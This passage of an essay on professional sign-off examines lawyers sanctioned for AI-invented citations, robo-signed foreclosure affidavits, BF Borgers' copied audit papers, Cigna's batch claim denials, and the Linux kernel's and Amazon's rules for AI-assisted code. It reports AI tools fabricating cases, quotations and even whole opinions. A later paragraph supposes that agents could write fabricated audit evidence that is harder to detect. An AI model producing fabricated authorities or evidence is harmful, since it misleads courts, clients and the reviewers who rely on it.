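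By 23 November 2026, Charlotin had found 2,334 cases in dozens of countries for *AI Hallucination Cases*. He generally includes a decision only if the judge found or implied that someone had relied on AI inventions, and did more than mention it in passing. With a few exceptions, he leaves out mere accusations, and he doesn't try to track every fake citation.

In *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, Langham (2026) counted the US cases in the database on 27 July for Maryland's bar association. The table uses her figures except for the 2023 and 2024 lawyer counts, which come from *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) and a related article, both by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. Vaquill's tally seems reliable because it counted 207 lawyer cases for 2025, close to Langham's 208.

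| Year | All US cases | Lawyers | People representing themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | 4 | At most 7 |
| 2024 | 37 | 14 | At most 23 |
| 2025 | 524 | 208 | 308 |
| 2026, to 27 July | 668 | 256 | 405 |

Part of the growth comes from how the cases are collected, because Charlotin had to search for the earlier ones afterwards, while people now send him new ones. But the growth is too large for that to explain all of it, and it disappointed people who expected the first scandal to be enough of a warning. The programmer Simon Willison thought in 2023 that the publicity would "inoculate" many lawyers, a guess he later called naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025).

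The database also shows that judges treat lawyers and people who represent themselves differently. Charlotin lists 34 US decisions from 4 to 17 November 2025. Thirteen involve lawyers, and four of those record a penalty: a fine and costs totalling $28,000, a costs order with a referral to the bar, a public censure, and an order to file the ruling in the lawyer's other pending cases. Three more lawyers had to explain themselves to the judge, three received a warning or admonishment, and three entries record no consequence. Of the 21 people who represented themselves, 18 received a warning or nothing, and only one had to pay anything ($100).

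### Four cases

The first widely known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, decided in New York in June 2023. According to Charlotin's summary, the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel found that they had acted in bad faith. He fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

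In March 2026 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Tennessee and three other states, went much further. According to Bush (2026) in *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn*, the lawyers Van Irion and Russ Egli filed briefs containing more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact. A footnote in the city's brief prompted the judges to look more closely. They ordered Irion and Egli to say who had written the briefs, whether they had used AI and how they had checked the citations. The two refused, objecting in part that a clerk had signed the order instead of a judge.

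The Sixth Circuit fined Egli and Irion $15,000 each and ordered them to pay the city's legal fees and twice its costs, because "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate". Both had already been disciplined for dishonesty. Tennessee's Supreme Court publicly censured Egli in 2017, and a federal trial court suspended Irion for five years in August 2025, while the two were still writing these briefs. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that the judges did not expressly find that AI had produced the fakes. They didn't need to, because a lawyer may not file a citation without reading it, whatever its source.

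The *LNU* case is closest to the situation of someone who signs an agent's work. At Mike Sethi's immigration firm, unlicensed law graduates wrote the legal arguments. The firm banned AI and told the writers to check their own citations. Sethi signed the briefs, and he and his colleague William Rounds admitted that they "do not normally vet citations" when they review a draft. The opening brief cited two nonexistent cases and attributed quotations to two real cases that did not contain them.

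The government's lawyers did not mention the fakes in their reply. Rounds noticed the two nonexistent cases while preparing for the hearing. Sethi then told the court they were typographical errors and offered real cases in their place, but these did not support his points. At the hearing, Rounds said three times that nobody had used AI before conceding it was possible. In June the judges fined each man $2,500 and suspended both from practising before the court for six months. They wrote that an honest admission at the start might have led to a lighter penalty.

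The fourth case involves Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's leading law firms. On 9 April 2026 it filed an emergency motion containing invented and inaccurate citations in a New York bankruptcy case. Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner raised the errors, according to The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*. The firm apologized to the judge on 18 April. It said it had not followed its own protocols, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026). Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) reports that the firm had already reviewed its other filings in the case and found no more errors that it attributed to AI.

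Opposing lawyers have a reason to look for errors, but they don't always catch invented citations. Sullivan & Cromwell's opponents found the errors within nine days, while the government's lawyers in *LNU* did not flag two nonexistent cases. Other invented citations have therefore probably gone unnoticed.

### Did penalties rise, and did cases fall?

The most severe penalties have become harsher. A federal court in Oregon made two lawyers pay a total of $110,204.38, mostly in legal fees, for citing 15 nonexistent cases and invented quotations. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, 14 of the 60 cases in a brief did not exist, and the lawyer kept filing fakes after the judge had warned him. According to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), the judge entered default judgment in February 2026, so the client lost the case. In October she also ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59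 in fees and costs.

In June a federal judge in Mississippi removed all four lawyers from a dispute in which both sides had cited invented cases, and barred two of them from the district for two years, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. Licensing bodies have begun to act too. California's state bar suspended a lawyer for a year, with only 30 days to serve, and brought charges against two others, according to Law360's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse*.

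The typical consequence has changed much less. Langham counted money penalties in 97 of the 524 US cases from 2025 (19 per cent) and in 58 of the 668 from 2026 (9 per cent). Judges referred 59 cases to disciplinary bodies in 2025 and 21 in the first seven months of 2026. Some of the 2026 cases had not finished, so the 2026 figures will rise. The most common penalty in both years was between $1,000 and $5,000, and only four penalties in 2025 and two in 2026 exceeded $50,000. A lawyer who doesn't check a brief therefore risks a much larger maximum loss than in 2023, though the likely loss is probably not much larger.

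The number of cases may be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by 23 November, according to Robert. He attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools. If he is right, the decline is weak evidence about whether sanctions work.

It is also unclear whether the fall extends to American lawyers. The quarterly figures probably cover every country, because the first two total 897 and Langham had found 668 US cases by late July. Vaquill counted 361 US lawyer cases for 2026 in data updated on 10 October, 105 more than Langham had found 75 days earlier. Cases were therefore added at about 1.4 a day, compared with 1.2 a day earlier in the year. Some of the additions may be older decisions that Charlotin found late. Judges also rule months after a lawyer files, so any effect of the heavy sanctions in early 2026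 would take time to appear.

Fewer cases would not necessarily mean fewer errors. The Ninth Circuit judges distinguish fabrications, such as a nonexistent case, from inaccuracies, such as a real case cited for something it does not say. They consider inaccuracies the greater danger in the long run, because a reader has to study the cited case to notice them. They cite a 2024 test in which two AI legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers to 17 and 33 per cent of questions. If newer tools invent fewer cases but still misread real ones, opponents and judges will catch a smaller share of the errors.

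### Who the lawyers were and why they did not check

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn studied 114 US cases that involved lawyers, drawn from Charlotin's database up to early October 2025. The cases involved 129 firms or government offices. Half were lawyers working alone, 40 per cent had between 2 and 25 lawyers, and only two firms had more than 1,000. The lawyers represented the plaintiff in 56 per cent of cases. Only 34 cases named the AI tool, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT.

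These figures don't prove that small firms are more careless. Pfefferkorn describes the profession as dominated by small practices, and nobody has published the share of AI-assisted filings that come from them. Small firms do have fewer people to catch errors before filing, and she notes that their lawyers often have heavy caseloads and too little support.

Lack of time is a common explanation. In a South Carolina bankruptcy case, a lawyer with 40 years' experience was rushing to finish a motion over a weekend. He asked Microsoft's Copilot for supporting cases and pasted in the results, according to National Law Review's *Don’t Let Your Lawyer’s AI Problem Become Yours*. The court ordered him to take courses but did not fine him.

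Other lawyers assumed a colleague would check. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes an Illinois court case in which a partner at a firm of about 440 lawyers used ChatGPT to write part of a brief. She said she knew other partners would review it. The lead lawyer reviewed it but said he did not consider checking the cases part of his final review. The other side found 14 places where the cited cases did not support the argument. In December 2025 the court sanctioned the firm $50,000 and the partner $10,000. Another court had already sanctioned her for at least 12 invalid citations, and she and several colleagues had published articles warning about unverified AI.

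Some lawyers used AI to check their filings. The lawyer in *Flycatcher* put his brief through three rounds of AI review and never looked up the cases himself. In a Louisiana case, a law clerk found invented quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The judge fined him $1,000. The programmers who asked a coding agent to check its own code made much the same mistake.

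All these explanations came from people facing punishment, and some judges did not believe what lawyers told them. Even so, the explanations have in common that the lawyers skipped an easy check, which matters for agent-produced work. Most of them could have found the errors by looking up the cases, which takes no unusual skill. Many reviewers in the experiments, by contrast, tried to check and still missed the defect.

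### Courts that ask for more than a signature

Some courts now want lawyers to confirm explicitly that they have checked their filings. In late May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules to require verification that the authorities identified in filings "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). A local rule in the Eastern District of Texas requires lawyers who use generative AI to verify what it produces. In *LNU*, the Ninth Circuit imposed a stricter requirement on a single firm. For two years, its lawyers must state under penalty of perjury whether they used AI and which tool, and certify that the signer reviewed the filing and that every citation and quotation refers to existing authority.

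Vaquill reports that the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered a certification rule for all its cases but declined to adopt one, saying the existing rules were enough. Legally this is reasonable, because a lawyer who signs without reading the cases is already breaking the rules.

A lawyer who must certify a check knows exactly what to do, even when busy. The lead lawyer in Illinois could say he did not think a final review included the cases, but he could hardly have said so after certifying that he had checked them. A false certificate is also easier to punish than an inadequate inquiry, because a lawyer who certifies a check that never happened has lied. When the other side has not asked for sanctions, some judges will impose them only if the lawyer acted in bad faith, as the judge in *Flycatcher* explained.

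But people can also sign a certificate without doing the check. Sethi's firm had rules against using AI and requiring writers to check citations, and Sullivan & Cromwell had its own protocols. Pfefferkorn suggests that every court could require lawyers to declare that they understand the limits of AI tools, but she expects some of them to sign and still file fake citations.

Software could do part of the job more reliably. A court's filing system could look up every citation and reject a brief that cites a case it can't find. This would catch most invented cases before a judge saw them, with little work for anyone. It would not catch a brief that misdescribes a real case, so the lawyer would still have to read the authorities, but could use the time saved by the lookup to do so.

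### What the signatures achieved

Sceptics of sign-off can fairly say that the signature failed in its main purpose, which is to make the signer check the work. Hundreds of licensed lawyers signed papers citing cases that did not exist, even though looking them up would have taken minutes and the penalties were public. Engineers and accountants who sign an agent's work will often face harder checks, and no opposing party will be looking for their mistakes. Since the threat of losing a licence did not make those lawyers look up a case, it is unlikely to make all signers do the checks their work requires.

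Defenders can reply that the signature made someone accountable, which a chatbot could not do. The judges in *Whiting* and *LNU* could sanction the lawyers for signing or presenting false material without first settling how each fake got into a brief. Sethi could not shift responsibility to an unlicensed writer or an AI company, because his was the only signature on the briefs.

The judges also used the signature to find other bad work. After finding the fakes in one of Sethi's briefs, they checked his briefs in two other pending cases and found five more citations to nonexistent cases. They then ordered him and Rounds to send the ruling to their clients, their opponents and the presiding judge in every case they were handling. When people find an error in a signed document, they can trace everything else the same person signed, which is difficult if a firm releases an agent's work anonymously.

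Holding signers accountable afterward still leaves other people with much of the harm. The *Flycatcher* client lost the case because of its lawyer, and the judges in *Whiting* had to verify every citation themselves. Judges also don't always hold the signer most responsible. In a Wyoming case in 2025, the lawyer who drafted a motion with AI paid $3,000, while two colleagues who signed it without reading it paid $1,000 each. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but sanctioned only two. The judge spared the local lawyer, who had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility for it.

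Nobody knows how often signers checked. Charlotin counts only the lawyers who were caught, not those who used AI and then found and removed its mistakes. If lawyers filed 20,000 AI-assisted papers in 2025, the 208 US cases would be about one in 96. If they filed two million, the cases would be about one in 9,600. The first rate would be a serious failure of the profession, while the second could mean almost every signer checks. Charlotin thinks there are not many cases, "all things considered".

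The number of undetected errors is also unknown, and there is no group of unsigned filings to compare. People who represent themselves account for more US cases than lawyers do. They sign their papers too and have no licence to lose, but they also have less legal training and may not have access to a legal database, so comparing the two groups would not show whether the licence made the difference.

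A researcher could learn more by drawing a random sample of Florida filings from before and after the rule change, looking up every citation by computer, and doing the same in a state that kept its old rules. The sample would include errors nobody noticed at the time, and would show whether asking lawyers to certify that they checked their citations makes more of them check. It would not show what happens without a signature, because every court paper has one.

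## Cases where more was signed than could be read

The lawyers who filed invented cases had time to look them up, but in some jobs the signer has more to sign than anyone could read, and the employer knows this. Three American examples include enough figures to estimate how long one signer had for each item. A fourth practice, plan-stamping by engineers, is much harder to measure. Unless a source gives the time directly, the estimates assume an eight-hour day or a 2,000-hour year spent on nothing else, so the real times were probably shorter.

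### Foreclosure affidavits

In 23 US states and jurisdictions, a lender has to go to court to take the home of a borrower who has stopped paying. The lender generally files an affidavit, a sworn statement that it holds the mortgage and that the borrower is behind. Judges routinely decided these cases from the documents, without a trial, so a lot depended on the affidavit being true.

In autumn 2010, reports emerged that employees of large mortgage companies were swearing to affidavits they hadn't read, a practice that became known as "robo-signing". The inspector general of the US housing department (HUD OIG) investigated the five largest servicers of government-insured mortgages. HUD OIG's *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) describes employees who admitted signing up to 600 documents a day, or one every 48 seconds. Most checked only that their own name was typed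 correctly. The bank's notaries stamped up to 1,000 documents a day, routinely without seeing anyone sign, although their job was to witness the signatures. Some notaries stamped documents before anyone had signed them.

The bank gave some of the signers the title "vice president of loan documentation", which came with no duties except signing. One had previously worked at a pizza restaurant and as a bank teller. When signers told management that they could not handle the workload, management cut the time allowed for processing from 5–7 days to 1–2. In a March 2008 email, a manager told them to sign by noon whatever arrived at nine, and suggested setting aside 30 minutes a day for it. They often had more than 100 affidavits to sign in a morning, so 30 minutes would have allowed less than 18 seconds for each.

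One mid-level manager tried to find out how many people the job needed. She and her staff planned to spend two weeks reading and verifying each affidavit before signing it. After a few days, senior managers noticed the large backlog and told her to go back to signing without reading. If verifying an affidavit took ten minutes, one person could do 48 a day, and the bank would have needed 12 or 13 people to replace each employee who signed 600 a day.

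The other servicers worked in much the same way. HUD OIG's *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012) reports that a team leader at Ally Financial testified to signing 400 affidavits a day, or one every 72 seconds. A Bank of America notary said the bank set a target of 75 to 80 documents an hour and evaluated him on whether he met it. American Banker's *Government Reports Detail Pressure on Foreclosure Workers* reports that Citi's employees signed 60 to 200 documents a day, which left them about two to eight minutes for each. A Citi spokesman said the bank had begun improving its procedures on its own initiative in 2009.

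Investigators could check only a few of the affidavits. Chase could document the borrower's debt in 4 of 36 affidavits, and the amount was wrong in 3 of those 4. Seven Bank of America affidavits had errors of $16 to $470 in the daily interest. Many of the affidavits may still have been right about the default, and these errors don't show that the banks foreclosed on people who were still paying.

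The servicers worked faster and needed fewer staff. Over two years, the government's mortgage insurance paid them $4.1 billion on 34,357 foreclosed homes in the jurisdictions that require a court case, or about $120,000 a home. Ten minutes of checking would have cost less than $10 per affidavit, even at $50 an hour.

In February 2012 the five servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states, covering their foreclosure practices generally. They also had to record every notarization and stop paying volume incentives that encourage "undue haste". The harshest individual sentence came in a related case, in which Lorraine Brown, who ran a document company called DocX, received five years in prison over more than a million fraudulently signed and notarized mortgage documents. HUD OIG recommended sanctions against lawyers who might have broken their professional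 duties, but not against the bank employees who had signed.

### BF Borgers

An audit partner can properly sign an opinion without reading every document behind it, because a team does the detailed work and a second experienced auditor reviews it. At BF Borgers, a firm near Denver, both safeguards failed.

PCAOB's *2021 Inspection B F Borgers CPA PC* (2022) shows that the firm went from 80 public-company clients in 2019 to 168 in 2021. One partner was responsible for 147 audits in a year, which allowed less than 14 hours for each. The two main reviewers had 103 and 74 audits, which allowed about 19 and 27 hours per audit, and the PCAOB doubted that either knew enough to do the job. All reviewers recorded their approval through one shared log-in, which other staff could also use. None of the ten audits the PCAOB inspected had enough evidence to support the opinion. The inspectors had picked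 audits that seemed risky, so the others may have been better.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, shut down the public-company practice of the audit firm BF Borgers in May 2024. The SEC (2024) found that staff had copied the working papers from earlier audits, changed the dates and presented them as new. The papers recorded planning meetings that never took place. According to Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *SEC permanently bans BF Borgers and its owner Benjamin Borgers*, one employee entered the approvals of the staff auditor, the partner and the reviewer within seconds of each other, using usernames that Borgers had supplied. At least 1,625 filings went out without the required second review.

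Without admitting or denying the findings, BF Borgers and its owner agreed to pay $14 million in penalties and accepted permanent suspensions from practising before the SEC. The penalties come to about $8,600 for each of the 1,625 filings, but a permanent suspension can be imposed only once, however many filings are involved.

Some of the harm fell on the clients. Stephen Foley of the Financial Times reported that more than 170 companies had to find a new auditor. Their accounts were not necessarily wrong. The PCAOB's inspectors did not classify any of the ten opinions as incorrect, and the SEC told companies they did not need to amend earlier reports solely because of its order. But investors had relied on audit opinions, and much of the evidence that was supposed to support them did not exist.

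### Insurance denials in 1.2 seconds

The insurer Cigna uses a system called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which compares each test or treatment with a list of the conditions Cigna accepts as a reason for it. In many states, a doctor employed by the insurer must review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna's doctors signed denials for the mismatches in batches without opening the patients' files. Internal documents showed that they denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

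At that speed, all 300,000 would take about 100 hours. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, which is about 40 hours of work at the average speed. At five minutes per claim, the same work would have taken about five years full-time.

The speed made the denials worthwhile. Former executives said an ordinary medical denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of the tests, so it had been cheaper to pay the claims. A doctor who earned $150 an hour and spent 1.2 seconds on each denial would cost five cents for each one. Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. It expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal. Doctors received a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases they had handled.

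One patient who did appeal was Nick van Terheyden, a physician. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency, calling the test "not medically necessary". It upheld the decision on appeal because he had no earlier record of a deficiency. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it built PXDX to speed up payment for routine screenings, and it denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews happen after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of them. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PXDX is an "algorithm". Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the totals on the spreadsheet were denials, and Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about them.

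Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who led the system's development, offered a better defence, that the system is meant to refuse claims Cigna has a right to refuse, and that having doctors check each one by hand would add costs that everyone eventually pays. This is essentially the argument for approving a system instead of requiring individual signatures. Doctors could decide carefully, once, which tests suit which conditions, and software could apply the list. But supporters of system approval would also want Cigna to measure how often the list was wrong, as it was in van Terheyden's case. They would not want a doctor's signature on each letter, because it suggested that the doctor had judged that claim individually.

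Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some claims but let at least some plaintiffs proceed with others, for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. He allowed these because Cigna's own requirements called for a human doctor to evaluate whether care was needed, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). A similar class action is under way in Connecticut. In *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, the two sides in California proposed a 29 October deadline for the plaintiffs to seek class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of other policyholders. Three years after the lawsuit began, no court had decided whether the fast denials were lawful.

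### Plan-stamping

An engineer who seals drawings without having directed the work breaks the rule of responsible charge, even after spending a day reading them. In a typical arrangement, a contractor or unlicensed designer who needs a seal to get a building permit pays an engineer to seal finished drawings.

Licensing boards generally know who holds a licence but not what each person has sealed, so it is hard to establish how long an engineer spent on each drawing. In a hypothetical case, an engineer who seals five sets of 20 sheets in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes a sheet, and no time to visit the site or rework a calculation. A board could work out the real time per sheet by asking an engineer for a list of sealed projects.

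The number of engineers punished for plan-stamping in boards' published disciplinary orders would be a poor measure of how much work engineers seal unread. Boards depend heavily on complaints, and a client who wanted a cheap seal and got one has no reason to complain. The count could also include engineers who carefully checked someone else's finished design, because that may break the same rule as sealing it without opening the file.

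Some high-volume sealing may also be reasonable. An engineer who designed a standard shed could seal it for 100 similar sites after checking only the ground and the wind load at each. A high number of seals is a reason to ask questions, but not proof of misconduct.

### What the cases share

| Case | One signer's load | Time for each item | Who gained | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo affidavits | Up to 600 a day | 48 seconds | The bank, in speed and staff | It joined a $25 billion settlement with four other servicers |
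| BF Borgers audits | 147 a year | Under 14 hours | The firm, which doubled its clients | $14 million in penalties and permanent suspensions |
| Cigna denials | 121,000 in two months | 1.2 seconds on average | Cigna and the health plans it manages | Lawsuits continue |
| Plan-stamping | Rarely known | Rarely known | The engineer, and the client who needs a permit | Board discipline, if anyone complains |

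There is limited evidence that pay per signature causes these practices, though people often blame it. Plan-stampers sell seals, and an audit firm earns more with more clients. But the bank employees often had other jobs at the bank, and their managers controlled them through deadlines and targets. ProPublica reported that Cigna counted its doctors' cases every month, but not that the doctors earned more for denying more.

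Signing had almost no immediate consequences for the signer, while refusing caused trouble right away. The Wells Fargo manager who checked affidavits created a backlog within days. Two Bank of America employees testified that they had raised concerns about the notarizations and that managers told them to continue, though one of those managers did not recall it. At Cigna, a doctor who opened the files would have taken many times longer than colleagues to clear the same list.

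Later checks were also rare, or slow to have consequences. Judges seldom questioned an affidavit that the borrower had not contested. Patients appealed about 0.2 per cent of the 49 million denials that US insurers issued in 2021, according to federal data cited by PBS News Hour. Inspectors did check BF Borgers and found serious deficiencies in eight of the nine audits they reviewed in 2019, but the firm went on to double its number of clients, and the SEC did not act until 2024. Colorado's accountancy board fined Borgers $5,000 early that year over audits of retirement plans, a small sum for a firm of that size.

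These signers approved good and bad items at nearly the same rate, so readers could learn almost nothing about quality from their signatures.

### How the signing came to light

The people who relied on the signatures rarely discovered the problem by reading the documents. The Ally team leader described his routine in sworn testimony for foreclosure cases in Florida and Maine. ProPublica obtained Cigna's internal spreadsheets and talked to former staff. The letter Van Terheyden received was so vague that he suspected nobody had considered his case, but he could not have known that the doctor who signed it had denied about 60,000 claims that month.

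The strongest evidence in each case was the number of signatures per person. Anyone could see that 147 audits for one partner was a problem without understanding the companies' accounts. US partners' names have been public since 2017, and Foley cites a data company's finding that Borgers signed more than 140 opinions in his last year, far more than any other accountant in the country. Publishing his name let anyone see the overload by counting, but it did not reduce his workload or stop companies from hiring him.

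### How common is unread signing?

These cases became famous because they went badly wrong, so they don't show how often professionals sign work they haven't read. There seems to be no general estimate, and the most striking rates come from samples that can't be generalized. HUD OIG found that all 21 of the Wells Fargo affidavits it sampled were unverified, but the sample was not statistical and the bank was already under suspicion. The ten bad audits at BF Borgers came from a group selected for risk.

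Larger audit firms do much better. PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 6 of the 64 PwC audits they reviewed in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. These figures are open to doubt, though. The article notes that the board and its inspection programme had largely changed, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calls the one-year improvement "remarkable". A deficiency also doesn't show that the partner left the papers unread, since a partner can study them closely and still accept too little evidence.

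Audit firms other than BF Borgers have also had heavy workloads. One partner at Marcum oversaw 75 public companies and a reviewer there had 118, according to Bloomberg Law's *BF Borgers Collapse Reveals Uncomfortable Truth About Accounting*. At Withum, a partner worked about 100 hours a week for two weeks. These firms also came to attention through regulators' findings, so they don't show what is normal either.

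Most signed work never turns out to be bad, as defenders of professional signatures can fairly point out. Bridges rarely fall down, and most companies never have to correct their accounts. But this is weaker evidence for signatures than it seems, because most of the work may have been good before anyone signed it. Critics can't easily show that signatures do little, either, because nobody knows how many errors careful signers quietly removed.

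### What agents would change

Agent-produced work most resembles these cases when it arrives finished, in a queue, with a deadline. The affidavits had their figures filled in, and PXDX had already made the decision, so the signer only had to approve. An agent can likewise prepare documents that used to take days to write, leaving a person only to approve them. Producing another document then costs almost nothing, but a person still needs time to read it, and the employer saves money only if that person reads faster or reads less.

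The volumes discussed for tax work are far below those at the banks. The tax firm in the earlier example had 12 minutes for each of its 2,000 returns, and would have to sign 20,000 in the same hours to get down to the Ally team leader's 72 seconds each. Twelve minutes may be too short for a proper review, but an accountant can do some real checking in that time. The greater danger may be gradual growth, because each increase in volume seems manageable compared with the one before. BF Borgers added 88 clients in about two years.

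BF Borgers' staff fabricated evidence of audits they had not done. An agent might instead do the work properly, tracing every transaction, but leave the partner too little time to confirm it. A partner who signs without reading could then be right nearly every time.

Agents could make fabricated evidence harder to spot. BF Borgers copied its working papers from one year to the next and changed the dates, so anyone who compared two years' papers could have noticed. Software that can write new, specific working papers for each client would leave no such trace. An inspector could not rely on those papers to show that anyone had done the work, and would have to check the client's own records.

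Agent work should be easier to police in one respect, because the review software can record when a signer opened each item, how long it stayed open and how many items the person approved that day. HUD OIG had to piece this together from interviews, incomplete production records and shipping logs. A firm with such records could spot a reviewer who spent 48 seconds on each item within a week. But Cigna had equivalent data in its monthly scorecards, and its managers used them to track how many cases each doctor cleared.

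## Sign-off in software, where there is no licence to lose

Software teams already keep the records that investigators had to piece together at the mortgage servicers. A programmer usually submits a change as a *pull request*, a proposal to add it to the shared code, and the system stores who approved it and when. Almost none of the approvers hold a licence. A careless one may lose a promotion, a job or colleagues' trust, but no board can stop them from working elsewhere, so L is small in the model of the signer's choice. The chance of tracing an error is often high, though, because faulty software tends to fail in front of its users and the stored history identifies the approver.

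### The Linux kernel's sign-off line

Anyone who sends a change to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, ends its description with "Signed-off-by" and their name and email address. In the early 2000s the SCO Group claimed in litigation that the kernel contained its code without permission. According to the Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)*, the kernel's maintainers responded by introducing a short certificate and the sign-off line so that contributors could trust one another's right to submit code and there would be a record of who had submitted what. Linus Torvalds wrote in *Start documenting the sign-off procedure in SubmittingPatches* that the purpose was better "tracking of who did what" as patches pass through several layers of maintainers.

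*Sign your work* describes a sign-off as certifying that a person wrote the patch or otherwise has the right to pass it on as open source. Under the first two clauses of the Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin*, the signer either created the contribution at least in part and may submit it, or built on earlier work that, to the best of their knowledge, has a suitable open-source licence. Like a notary's stamp, the sign-off certifies where something came from, and neither clause mentions whether the code works or whether the signer tested it.

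Kernel developers record review separately from sign-off. A patch that Christian Brauner proposed in July, for example, has his sign-off, another from Jonathan Corbet, and "Reviewed-by" lines from three other developers. A reader can see who vouched for the patch's origin and who claims to have examined it. An engineer's seal or a CPA's signature does not distinguish between the two.

### What the kernel requires when an AI helped

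Linux kernel maintainers agreed at their 2025 summit that a human must be accountable for every patch, that contributors should disclose any AI tools they use, and that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome. Sasha Levin promised to write this down without committing to enforce it, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The resulting document shipped with Linux 7.0.

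The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add a Signed-off-by line, because only humans can legally certify the DCO. The person who submits the patch must:

- review all of the AI-generated code;
- make sure it complies with the licensing requirements;
- add their own sign-off;
- take full responsibility for the contribution.

This rule adds a duty of review that the certificate does not contain. A person who signs AI-written code now implies that they read it, although the sign-off line looks the same as before.

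The certificate is also hard to apply to such code. Someone who gave an agent a one-line request and submitted the result may struggle to claim they created it even "in part". They can't easily find out whether the agent reproduced someone else's code from its training data. Because the second clause is limited to the best of the signer's knowledge, a person could sign honestly while knowing almost nothing about where the code came from.

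Contributors should record the AI's part in an "Assisted-by" line that names the tool and the model version. Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, proposed shortening the line to "Assisted-by: LLM", because naming models gives proprietary software companies free advertising and adds little useful information. In an earlier draft, Brauner argued that the short form would still tell reviewers which patches needed special care. Another proposed patch, on the automated testing service syzbot, would delete the attribution section.

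Brauner is right that a reviewer learns little about a single patch from a model's name. The name would matter more if developers later found that one version tended to make a particular mistake. They could then search the kernel's history for every patch written with that version, much as the judges in *LNU* went back through Sethi's other briefs. With the shorter line, they would have to search all the AI-assisted patches.

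### Amazon's disputed approval rule

Companies can require a senior colleague's approval as well as the author's. In March 2026, the Financial Times report *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* described a briefing note by Amazon senior vice president Dave Treadwell, who wrote that engineers below senior level need a more experienced colleague to approve every change they make with AI help. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presented this as a new requirement.

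The note followed four serious incidents on Amazon's retail website in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out or seeing account information and prices. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before the meeting.

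Amazon disputes much of this. In a public statement, it said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false, that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident that involved AI, it said, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and the company's systems then let the mistake spread further than it should have. Amazon also told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

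The accounts may conflict less than they seem to. NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across critical engineering systems*, citing Business Insider, reports that Treadwell announced temporary "controlled friction" for changes to about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Extra checks on every change to those systems would apply whether or not AI was involved. Amazon does not seem to have published figures on whether incidents fell afterwards, so the episode provides no evidence that senior approval works.

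If Amazon's description of the incident is accurate, the reported rule might not have prevented it. An engineer who follows a chatbot's bad advice may write the change personally and not think of it as AI-assisted. A senior reviewer would also have had to know that the wiki was out of date to catch the mistake. Amazon says it updated its internal guidance. Limiting how far one mistake can spread would help no matter who made it.

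### What happened when output doubled

The best data on approving a growing volume of work come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests (changes added to the shared code) per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

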